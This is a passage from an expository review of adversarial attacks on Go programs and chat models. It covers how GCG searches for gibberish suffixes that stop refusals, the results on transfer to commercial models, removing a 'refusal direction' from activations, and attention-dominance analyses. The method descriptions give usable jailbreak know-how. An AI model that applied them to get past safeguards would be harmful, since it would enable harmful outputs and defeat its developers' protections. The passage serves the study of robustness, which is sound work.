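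KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that this leads it to learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it by self-play until it reached top human level, and it still lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it. The original adversary, without adaptation, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots. That would fit the finding of Li and colleagues that image perturbations transfer between network designs more readily than between training methods, but nobody has yet run the equivalent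 comparison in Go.

The various rings look nearly the same to a person, who can defeat them all by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured. KataGo instead seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring, which is a failure of generalization. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work, and people who train language models against found inputs have the same hope. In their Go experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search that needs less computing and finds adversarial settings without gradients or training. Such searches could make a large enough collection practical, but they would also help attackers.

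### KataGo's goal

KataGo's estimates suggest that it was not losing on purpose, though its moves alone might give that impression. It estimated its chance of winning at above 99% while the adversary closed the trap. KataGo chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning, and for rings the estimate is badly wrong. More search often corrects the estimate, and KataGo then saves the ring.

Researchers know from KataGo's design that it plays to win, and the lost games add nothing to that knowledge. A program with a different goal would fail in the same way if it relied on an equally bad estimate. In the terms used for text, the ring attack exposes a learned regularity, a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in ordinary games but fails on rings.

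### How far the case carries over to chat models

Go has exact rules and an opponent trying to win, whereas a chat model answers requests with no agreed way to score its answers. Tseng and colleagues argue that these differences should make Go programs easier to protect. On average, KataGo plays far better than any human, an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and training consists of games against an opponent. If Go programs still aren't robust, they expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

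That argument is a reasonable warning that skill does not guarantee robustness, but a weaker guide to what causes failures in chat models. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and language models do not learn most of what they know through self-play, the main suspected cause. The attacker also benefits from an opponent that does not change between games. In *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that human experts would remember a trick that beat them or hear about it from others, while a program keeps losing until someone retrains it. The same is true of a chat model with fixed weights, which is a reason to expect repeatable attacks on it, whatever their cause.

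The main difference between the two cases is that researchers can interpret a failure more easily in Go. The rules determine whether KataGo lost, an expert can find the mistake, and KataGo's win estimate shows that it misjudged the position. When a gibberish string makes a chat model comply with a harmful request, people may not be able to tell what in the string caused this. The model also gives no estimate of its success at a known goal, so researchers cannot separate bad judgement from a different aim as they can with KataGo.

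## Suffixes that make chat models stop refusing

The best-known optimized inputs for chat models are suffixes that stop a model from refusing. An attacker adds a gibberish string to the end of a harmful request, and the model then answers it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to find such suffixes. Many chat models have public weights, so researchers can trace how a suffix changes the computation inside the network.

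### How GCG picks its tokens

A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and a compliant answer with one such as "Sure, here is". GCG searches for a suffix that makes a compliant opening as probable as possible, and relies on the model to continue complying from there. The loss it minimizes is the negative logarithm of that opening's probability.

The phrase also repeats the request. Otherwise, a suffix could succeed by replacing the request with a harmless one, such as telling a joke, because the model would begin its answer with "Sure".

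This target affects what a successful suffix can show, because the search rewards a suffix only for getting the model to start complying, not for harmful content itself. The harmful aim comes from the user's request.

To compute a gradient for discrete tokens, GCG represents the token at each position as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model's arithmetic also works for values between 0 and 1, although no text corresponds to them, so GCG can compute a gradient with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. A candidate's entry minus the current token's entry estimates how much the loss would change if the candidate replaced the current token.

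Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the suffix has one position, which currently holds "lamp". With that token, the agreeing phrase has a probability of 2%, so the loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Token | Gradient entry | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | Actual loss | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0.4 | – | – | 3.91 | 2% |
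| river | −2.1 | −2.5 | 1.41 | 4.61 | 1% |
| seven | −1.2 | −1.6 | 2.31 | 2.53 | 8% |
| green | −0.5 | −0.9 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 4% |
| the | 0.9 | +0.5 | 4.41 | – | – |

The program shortlists "river", "seven" and "green" and runs the model once with each. The gradient favoured "river", but "river" makes the agreeing phrase less probable. The program therefore chooses "seven", which raises the probability from 2% to 8%.

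The estimate for "river" was wrong because a gradient gives only the slope at the current token, while a swap is a large step. Let t be the distance travelled from "lamp" (t = 0) to "river" (t = 1), and suppose the loss follows the curve

L(t) = 3.91 − 2.5t + 3.2t²

The loss falls at first, as the gradient predicts, and reaches its minimum of about 3.42 at t = 0.39. No token exists at that point, and by t = 1 the loss has risen to 4.61.

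A real suffix has several positions, so GCG makes a shortlist for each, tests a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists, keeps the best one, computes new gradients and repeats. To find a suffix that works on many requests, it minimizes the sum of the losses for a set of requests. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, attempted to comply with 98% of the new requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 84%. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position before it tests any swaps, reached 98% on Vicuna and 35% on Llama-2.

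### Transfer to commercial models

Zou and colleagues could not compute gradients for commercial models because their weights are secret, so they optimized suffixes on open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families and added them to requests to the commercial models (test 1). The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests with which each model tried to comply.

| Model | Request alone | Plus an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | Plus one suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several suffixes worked |
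|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures in the last column made the work famous, although the paper's text gives slightly higher ones for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (87.9% and 53.6%). That column suits a security assessment, since an attacker can try several strings, but the column for one suffix is more useful for judging what a suffix shows about a model. For PaLM-2, the researchers sampled eight answers per request and counted a success if any complied, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

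Simply instructing the model to begin with "Sure, here's" did little to reduce refusals, even though the search optimizes for almost exactly that opening. So the suffixes must do more than convey that instruction.

Zou and colleagues suspected that much of the transfer occurred because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Adversarial images are known to transfer especially well between a network and a copy trained on its outputs. This would explain why GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable, but not the results for Claude 1 and PaLM-2, which the researchers attributed tentatively to similar training text. They also suggested that the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues might explain why one string can mislead several networks.

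As the search continued, the loss on the open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, kept falling, but success on the commercial models rose and then declined. The later swaps apparently fitted the suffix to details of the two open models that other models lack.

### The dispute over transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured the increase in the share of harmful answers, averaged over three suffixes from separate runs. Suffixes found using Vicuna and Guanaco had some effect on a few other models, but the average increase was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and on one version of Starling-7B.

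Suffixes optimized on the 7B version of Llama 2 also failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. They often failed even on the model they were optimized on. Three suffixes optimized on the 13B version raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues mostly reported their best suffix or counted a success if any of several worked, which shows that transferable suffixes exist. Meade and colleagues averaged over runs and found that a single run of GCG seldom produces one. They also had a trained classifier judge the answers and used a more varied set of requests, because many in the original collection were near-duplicates.

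The researchers did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was little affected. This fits the explanation that Vicuna is partly a copy of ChatGPT, but they warn that OpenAI may have patched its models or added filters without announcing it. They also stopped every search after 24 hours, when some had made no progress, so their results may understate what a longer search would find.

The most informative comparison by Meade and colleagues is between two ways developers had trained models to refuse. Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling had gone through preference optimization, which rewards a model for answers that people or another model prefer. The other models had learned by imitating example answers. Meade and colleagues also made an imitating copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on its answers. On five collections of harmful requests without suffixes, the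 copy gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average and the original never did. But GCG found effective suffixes for the copy within its first few steps, and they worked much more often than suffixes for the original.

Ordinary testing would have rated the two models as almost equally safe (test 6). The optimized inputs revealed a difference in how their refusals generalized, which came from training. When a suffix did work on a model trained by imitation, it usually also worked on new requests, including requests for hate speech, which the optimization set did not cover. So a suffix that fails on other models can still show something general about the model it was made for.

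Preference optimization gives only partial protection against GCG strings. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists results for strings tailored to each request in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The strings succeeded on 34.5% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained with preference optimization, and 79.5% of requests to Qwen-7B-Chat, which had learned to refuse by imitation. Without an attack, the figures were 0% and 7%.

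### Measurements on newer models

Later tests found the same wide variation. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, optimized each suffix on one request and measured its universality, the share of other harmful requests on which it works. The average was 35.1% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11.2% on Gemma-2-2B and 2.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found GCG ineffective on both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two sets of results roughly agree for Llama but not for Gemma. The groups used different classifiers to decide whether an answer was harmful, which may explain part of the gap.

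In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (October 2026) used a faster variant of GCG and scored answers from 0 to 1 by how effectively they fulfilled the harmful request. With suffixes, the average score was 0.527 on Qwen3-8B and 0.340 on Llama-3.1-8B. In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) ran a small exploratory test on a language model that refines its whole answer at once instead of writing it from left to right, and had little success with suffixes.

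These figures come from direct attacks on small open models, so they don't measure how often the attacks transfer to the commercial systems of 2026. Zou and colleagues tested transfer on systems from 2023. They informed the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working.

### A direction that controls refusal

Universality and transfer show how widely a suffix works, but they don't show how it works. At each token position, every layer of a language model adds to a long list of numbers called the activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Chat software wraps each message in a fixed template, which puts a few tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer should begin. Researchers often examine the activations at these tokens.

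Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages is a vector:

r = (mean for harmful instructions) − (mean for harmless instructions)

They computed such a vector for every layer and every template token after the message. They selected the one that best controlled refusal on other examples and called it the refusal direction.

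They tested it with two interventions. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and x is an activation vector, then

x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

removes everything in x that points along the refusal direction. In a space of two dimensions, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5). The dot product r̂ · x is 3 + 4 = 7, so x′ = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The second intervention adds the vector instead: x′ = x + r.

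In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma-7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

One direction evidently has a strong influence on refusal, but it may not account for all refusals. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the weights of several models and tested them on HarmBench. The Qwen models then complied with about 80% of requests. The Llama 2 models complied with only 22.6% at 7B and 4.4% at 70B when the developer's standard safety instructions came before the request.

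Arditi and colleagues then did a preliminary study of how a suffix affects this direction (test 3). Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and eight of them contribute strongly to the refusal direction. The suffix reduced their contribution and shifted their attention away from the instruction. The gibberish string thus acts on the same internal signal that separates ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, so it is unlikely to work through a separate mechanism.

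The refusal direction may combine recognizing that a request is harmful with deciding to refuse it. Yeo and colleagues found separate sets of features for harm and refusal using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppressing the harm features lowered the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, by 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.37 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features. Recognizing harm therefore helps cause refusal, and an attack could interfere at either stage. Yeo and colleagues report that adversarial prompts suppress specific features connected with refusal.

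### The path from the suffix to the answer

Ben-Tov and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of how suffixes work. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimized on one request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The suffixes also did more than make the model begin its answer with an agreeing phrase. Even when the researchers wrote that phrase into the answer themselves, the model complied more often with a GCG suffix than with a meaningless one.

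To find how the suffix takes effect, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful prompts and blocked chosen later tokens from attending to the suffix, a method known as attention knockout. When they blocked the template tokens just before the answer, almost every attack failed, even if they forced the answer to begin with "Sure". When they supplied the whole agreeing phrase, blocking the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of successful attacks for most suffixes. Blocking the answer's own tokens only occasionally had an effect.

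The first result alone is not surprising, because template tokens that cannot attend to the suffix receive much the same information as they would from an ordinary harmful request. The comparison with the other paths is more informative, because direct attention from the answer to the suffix hardly matters.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction. They paired 300 failed prompts with successful ones that had the same instruction, then copied what attention had delivered to the template tokens in the successful prompt into the failed one, a method called patching. The model then complied in most cases, although the text of the failed prompt was unchanged. A suffix's effect therefore depends largely on what it puts into a few tokens before the answer starts.

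### Measuring how far a suffix takes over

Attention delivers a vector to each token, and that vector is the sum of contributions from the token itself and the tokens before it. Ben-Tov and colleagues used this to measure how much a part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. Let Yᵢ be the contribution of token i in some layer, Y the sum of all contributions, and T a part of the prompt, such as the suffix. The dominance score of T is

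D(T) = ((sum of Yᵢ for all i in T) · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The scores of all parts add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0). Then Y = (4, 2) and ‖Y‖² = 16 + 4 = 20. The suffix has a score of (12 + 2)/20 = 0.7, the request has 2/20 = 0.1, and the rest has 4/20 = 0.2.

The researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text after the same 30 harmful instructions:

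- random characters or words;
- irrelevant sentences, such as a historical fact;
- instructions about formatting;
- forceful demands for a harmless opening, such as a greeting;
- forceful demands that the model agree and cooperate, which people had written as jailbreaks.

In the upper half of the network, the GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as any of the others, while the request's contribution was unusually small. In one example, the request's contribution began to fade after the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated from about the sixteenth.

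Dominance is also linked to universality, the share of requests on which a suffix works. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the dominance score of each of 350 suffixes over a set of instructions and compared it with the suffix's universality. In layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The trend persisted when they used only prompts that the model had refused, so strong dominance isn't merely a by-product of a successful attack. But the correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variance in the ranks, so a dominant suffix is not always universal. Dominance in the first and last layers had no relation to universality.

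An intervention gives stronger evidence that dominance matters. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention score, and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. On a collection of GCG prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma-2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general ability dropped by at most about two percentage points. The selection did not require knowing where the suffix was, so these few strong contributions seem to matter much more for the attacks than for ordinary use.

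Most of this work concerns one small model and one search method. It also measures how much a suffix contributes to the template tokens, but does not establish what that contribution represents in the model.

### Concepts that shift before the answer

Scherbakov and colleagues addressed that question with 1,036 directions, each representing a pair of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they had other language models write 1,000 stories illustrating one concept and 1,000 illustrating its opposite. They computed the direction as the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories, the same calculation that produced the refusal direction. They checked the directions by using them to find examples of the concepts in real conversations and web pages. They also added them to activations, which changed the models' answers in the expected way.

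They then compared the activations at the last template token with and without a GCG suffix. The suffixes shifted Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B towards the unsafe side of several pairs before the models had started to answer. The largest shifts included those towards generating harmful content, disclosing secrets, pursuing proxy objectives and gaming a preference model (a model that scores answers during training). On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling encoded requests, and the suffixes themselves look like ciphers.

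The names of these concepts suggest more than the measurement can support. A shift towards "gaming a preference model", for example, is not evidence that the model was trying to game anything. Scherbakov and colleagues chose all 1,036 pairs for their relevance to AI safety, so whichever concepts moved most were likely to have names of this kind. They also warn that a high reading can come from a neighbouring or correlated direction. "Generating harmful content" is a fair description of what a model is about to do when an attack succeeds, and associated concepts may move with it.

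The directions have some causal influence. When Scherbakov and colleagues pushed the activations the opposite way, the average score of harmful answers fell from 0.527 to 0.079 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 on Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing in random directions lowered the scores to 0.377 on Qwen and 0.332 on Llama, so disturbing the suffix in any way could account for about a third of the improvement on Qwen but almost none of it on Llama. Refusals of harmless requests stayed between 0% and 0.6%, so the treatment did not simply make the models refuse everything.

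### Drowning out the request or engaging a concept

These findings support two readings of what a suffix does. The first is that the model refuses when information about a harmful request reaches the template tokens, and a strong suffix displaces that information. The dominance scores fit this reading, as does the finding that the suffix draws attention heads away from the instruction.

The suffix cannot completely block the model's access to the request, because the model goes on to answer it. The knockout experiments suggest how the suffix can still prevent a refusal. It acts mainly at the template tokens, and the tokens of the answer can still attend directly to the request. The model could then fail to identify the request as something to refuse, yet have all the information it needs to carry it out.

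The other reading is that the suffix engages concepts that ordinary prompts also use. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance along one fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed GCG prompts, and found similar correlations with universality. Strings that look nothing alike thus seem to push the template tokens in a similar direction. If drowning out were the whole explanation, any sufficiently dominant string should work, whatever it adds to the activations. The concept shifts also support this reading, as does Zou and colleagues' observation that parts of some strings read like rough instructions about how to phrase the answer. They had the impression that such fragments were more common when they optimized a string on more requests and models.

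The two readings are compatible, and the evidence favours a mixture. A suffix that weakens the signal for harm and adds one for compliance would produce all of these results. To separate the two, researchers could compare GCG suffixes with equally successful hand-written jailbreaks. If both shift the same concepts by similar amounts, the suffix is acting on something that ordinary language also affects. If dominance is high but the shifts differ, drowning out is the better description. The dominance scores already show that hand-written jailbreaks dominate the template tokens much less than GCG suffixes do.

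On either reading, the suffixes are more than artifacts in the strict sense. The exact tokens often depend on one network, as failures to transfer to other models show, but the suffixes work by interfering with a signal that the model also uses for ordinary requests. They show that the model has learned to refuse in a way that depends on this signal reaching a few tokens just before the answer.

### What this implies about goals

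If a suffix works by suppressing the signal from the request that would have made the model refuse, its success is not evidence that the model has a harmful goal. If the suffix instead engages a concept such as generating harmful content, the model must represent that concept, but it also needs the concept to recognize requests it should refuse.

In all these attacks, the user asks for something harmful and the model provides it. A model whose refusals have been disabled is still following requests, as chat models normally do, so its compliance is not evidence of a harmful goal. One example of such evidence would be a suffix that led a model to cause harm when the user had asked for something innocent, and to try another way when the first one failed.

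The experiments provide more evidence about whether models have a goal of preventing harm. If a model with that goal couldn't refuse openly, it might still give a vague answer, leave out a crucial step or try to talk the user out of the plan. The models that Arditi and colleagues altered often just complied, and in the yoga example a model refused where there was no harm to prevent. In these models, refusal looks more like a trained response to a signal than one of several ways to prevent harm.

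That inference could be wrong, because removing the refusal direction may also stop the model from recognizing that a request is harmful. Without that recognition, we wouldn't expect the model to prevent the harm by other means. Yeo and colleagues found that harm features and refusal features are separate, so researchers could test this by suppressing only the refusal features, confirming that the harm features remain active, and checking whether the model still withholds anything.

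## Gibberish that makes a model say a sentence chosen in advance

A suffix that stops a refusal only has to change how the answer begins, because the user's request supplies the topic. Cherepanova and Zou instead used GCG to look for strings that, with nothing else in the prompt, make a chat model say one particular sentence, such as the one about Hennepin Avenue. They succeeded with so many kinds of sentence that it is unclear what a forced output shows about a model.

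The experiment used 800 target sentences, 200 from each of four sources: the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the openings of corporate emails, and a collection of threats, profanity and other toxic text. The models were two sizes each of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, all from 2023. Each search had 1,000 rounds to swap tokens in a 20-token string, and an attempt succeeded only if the model's answer contained the exact target sentence.

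| Model | Toxic text | Wikipedia | News headlines | Corporate emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 81% | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 77% | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 42% | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Longer targets were much harder to elicit. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna 7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama 2. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

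### Toxic sentences were the easiest to force

Developers had trained all four models to avoid toxic text, yet toxic sentences were the easiest to elicit from each one. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the safety training may not extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language.

A comparison with plain English supports the researchers' view. They also asked for each sentence with the words "Repeat this sentence" and measured how probable the target then was. On Llama 2 7B, their figures work out to a typical probability of about 15% per token for Wikipedia sentences and 8% for toxic ones. After the gibberish strings, the figures were about 55% for Wikipedia sentences and 62% for toxic ones. In all four models, toxic sentences were less probable than Wikipedia sentences after a plain request and more probable after gibberish. We would expect this if safety training had changed how the models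 respond to plain requests but not how they respond to gibberish.

Toxic sentences may have been easy targets because they were predictable, rather than because the models lean towards toxicity. The four sets of targets differed in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Toxic and Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity, while headlines and emails had higher averages and were harder to force. However, Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend when they compared individual sentences.

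*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) partially replicates this result on somewhat newer models. Rando and Vaiter used random search to find meaningless 100-token inputs that produced harmful answers for 52% to 90% of their targets, depending on the model. They tried only harmful targets, so the comparison with harmless sentences still rests on models from 2023.

Gibberish written without a search over individual tokens has much less control over a model's output. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), a language model wrote gibberish that could raise or lower another model's accuracy on test questions but could not make it always choose option A.

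### Order in the strings

The models gave the optimized strings probabilities as low as those of random tokens, but the strings had some structure. On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, although strings with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. Some other tokens were related to the sentence's source, such as the "wiki" tokens in strings for Wikipedia sentences and the "news" and "title" tokens that sometimes appeared in strings for headlines.

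Cherepanova and Zou also measured conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token when the one before it is known. It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the optimized strings and 12.06 for natural prompts. On this measure, the optimized strings were about a fifth of the way from random tokens to ordinary language. AutoPrompt, the older search method, succeeded on 15% of Wikipedia targets on Llama 2 7B, compared with 40% for GCG. But its strings produced similar activations, so the structure is probably not specific to GCG.

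In one failed attempt, the target sentence described "Moskva" as the second and final album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The string included "Mosk", "Russian", "Studio", "finishing" and "zweiten", a German word for "second". Vicuna answered with almost the right sentence but named a different Russian band. The string had conveyed most of the content, and the model filled in the rest with something plausible.

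The strings were fragile despite this structure. Changing one token broke over 70% of the working strings, changing two broke over 90%, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. A string may draw on associations the model has and still work only in almost exactly the form the search found.

### If any sentence can be forced

These results raise the objection behind test 5, that if a search can make a model say almost any sentence, making it say a bad one is no evidence of a disposition.

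Counting the possible prompts seems to strengthen the objection. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97 bits per token, so a prompt of 20 tokens carries

20 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 299 bits

and there are about 2^299 such prompts. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 15 tokens takes only 15 × 14.97 ≈ 224 bits. If the prompts were spread evenly over the possible answers, every 15-token sequence would have about 2^75 prompts that produce it.

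Specifying an English sentence takes even fewer bits, because the model can predict much of it. Cherepanova and Zou report an average perplexity of 3.19 on Llama 2 7B for a set of sentences about Harry Potter. Their other perplexity figures appear to be natural logarithms. If this one is too, it equals about 4.6 bits per token, or 69 bits for 15 tokens.

Cherepanova and Zou succeeded with fewer than 3% of random target strings, although by this reasoning short ones should also be easy to force. The success rate was low because prompts are not spread evenly over answers. A chat model that receives random tokens typically replies that the message makes no sense, so a vast number of prompts share much the same answer. Most of the rest probably lead to fluent text, which is what the model learned to write. For many random strings, there may be no 20-token prompt that produces them. Even if one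 exists, the search can easily miss it, since 1,000 rounds with 256 candidates each test only about 2^18 of the 2^299 possible prompts.

A model that always picks the most probable token gives one answer per prompt, so 2^299 prompts can produce at most 2^299 answers. Most random strings longer than 20 tokens therefore can't be produced by any of these prompts, but this limit doesn't guarantee that a particular shorter string can be.

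### How much control an input gives

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of this theoretical control an attacker can use. A model first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. Fort adjusted these numbers directly, much as an attacker adjusts pixels, to force random sequences of tokens. He let a be the number of input tokens whose vectors he controlled and t_max the target length at which half of the attempts succeeded. The relation was close to a straight line:

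t_max = κ · a

The constant κ was about 24 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and 105 to 128 for the two largest (1.4 and 2.8 billion). In the two largest models, controlling a single input vector was therefore enough to dictate roughly a hundred output tokens.

Fort explains κ by comparing bits of input with bits of output:

κ = d · p / (χ · log₂ V)

Here d is the number of entries in a vector, p the bits per entry and V the size of the vocabulary. χ is the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one output bit. For the smallest Pythia model, one vector holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and an output token takes 15.6 bits. If every input bit fixed one output bit, a vector would control 525 tokens. It controlled 24.2, so χ is about 21.7.

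Swapping tokens gives far less control, because a token carries far fewer bits than a vector. On the same model, Fort needed about eight input tokens to force each randomly chosen output token, which makes χ about 8.3. He concludes that models are vulnerable mainly because attackers control many more input dimensions than they need to specify an output. This explanation doesn't involve what a model tends to do, so it supports the objection.

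Fort used random targets, but a model can be made to produce ordinary text with less control. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained single input vectors to make a model reproduce long passages. On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector removed a similar amount of uncertainty in both cases, averaging 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words, so the limit depends on how much of the text the model cannot predict. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave the same maximum as the books, so familiarity with the exact text made little difference.

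These findings give a rough estimate of how much output a prompt could control in Cherepanova and Zou's experiment. A 20-token prompt holds about 299 bits, so at 8.3 input bits per output bit it would control about 299/8.3 = 36 bits. That would fix two or three random tokens, or about eight tokens of a sentence that averages 4.6 bits per token. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because Fort's model was much smaller and his token search was simpler than GCG. But it is consistent with the near-total failure on random strings and the steep drop in success for longer sentences.

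Cherepanova and Zou explain that drop differently, suggesting that the gibberish mainly influences the first few words of the answer. Fort's results make the distance between the attack and the target words a less likely cause, at least for attacks that alter vectors. On the smallest Pythia model, his attack was as strong with 100 unrelated tokens between the altered vectors and the target as with none.

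### Effort as evidence

Even if a model can be forced to say almost any sentence, some sentences take more effort than others, and that difference may be informative. Outputs that are already likely tend to take little effort. Bhargava and colleagues found that prompts of up to ten tokens could make a given one of the 75 most likely next tokens the model's first choice at least 85% of the time.

Cherepanova and Zou used the difficulty of forcing a sentence to study unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou tried to make both versions produce 60 sentences about the books, and succeeded with 66% on the original and 36% on the unlearned one. Average perplexity was 3.19 on the original and 4.28 on the unlearned version, so a 15-token sentence went from about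 69 bits to 93. The sentences and the search were the same, so the unlearning very probably caused the difference.

It is less clear whether the difference reflects knowledge of the books. Some of the 60 sentences are false, including one that gives Hermione a white cat named Snowy (in the books the cat is ginger and called Crookshanks). A string that forces this sentence cannot be recovering a fact from the books. The 36% also doesn't show that knowledge survived the unlearning, because the rate might be just as high for a model never trained on the books. Without a test on unrelated sentences, we can't tell whether unlearning made the model harder to force in general.

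### Prompts shorter than the text

A stricter test comes from Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. They call a text from the training data memorized if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text can make the model reproduce it exactly. Their measure is

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it

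and a ratio above 1 counts as memorized. To estimate it, they run GCG with a five-token prompt. After a success they try again with one token fewer, and after a failure with five more and a longer search.

On Pythia-1.4B, none of 100 random strings and none of the sentences from news articles published after the model's training had a ratio above 1. The share was 47% for famous quotations and 11% for ChatGPT's paraphrases of them. Random search gave the same overall pattern as GCG, so the differences don't come from GCG's use of gradients.

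The zeros are the best reply to the objection. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that optimized prompts can elicit text a model has never seen, but in their tests the prompt was always at least as long as that text. Fort's measurements suggest why. At 8.3 input bits per output bit, a prompt shorter than the text could elicit it only if the model's predictions could encode the text in less than about 2 bits per token. Ordinary sentences usually take more bits than that, while memorized ones can take almost none.

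The test can miss a memorized text if the search doesn't find the shortest prompt. It can also wrongly count an answer as memorized, since "count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt for a very long answer that a model need not have memorized. The paraphrases that passed suggest that familiar content can also help a text pass when its exact wording is new.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also applied their test to the unlearned Harry Potter model. The share of texts with a ratio above 1 fell only from 57% to 50%, a much smaller drop than Cherepanova and Zou found. Schwarzschild's group adjusted the prompt length to each text, while Cherepanova and Zou always used 20 tokens, so the size of the drop evidently depends on the test as well as the model. The unlearned model still answered ordinary questions about the books correctly in Russian, which is more direct evidence that it had kept some of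 the knowledge.

### Attacks too strong to measure anything

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) challenge the use of effort as evidence. Their attack optimizes soft tokens, which are input vectors that need not match any real token. They tested it on questions and answers about invented authors, so they could include a model that had never seen the answers.

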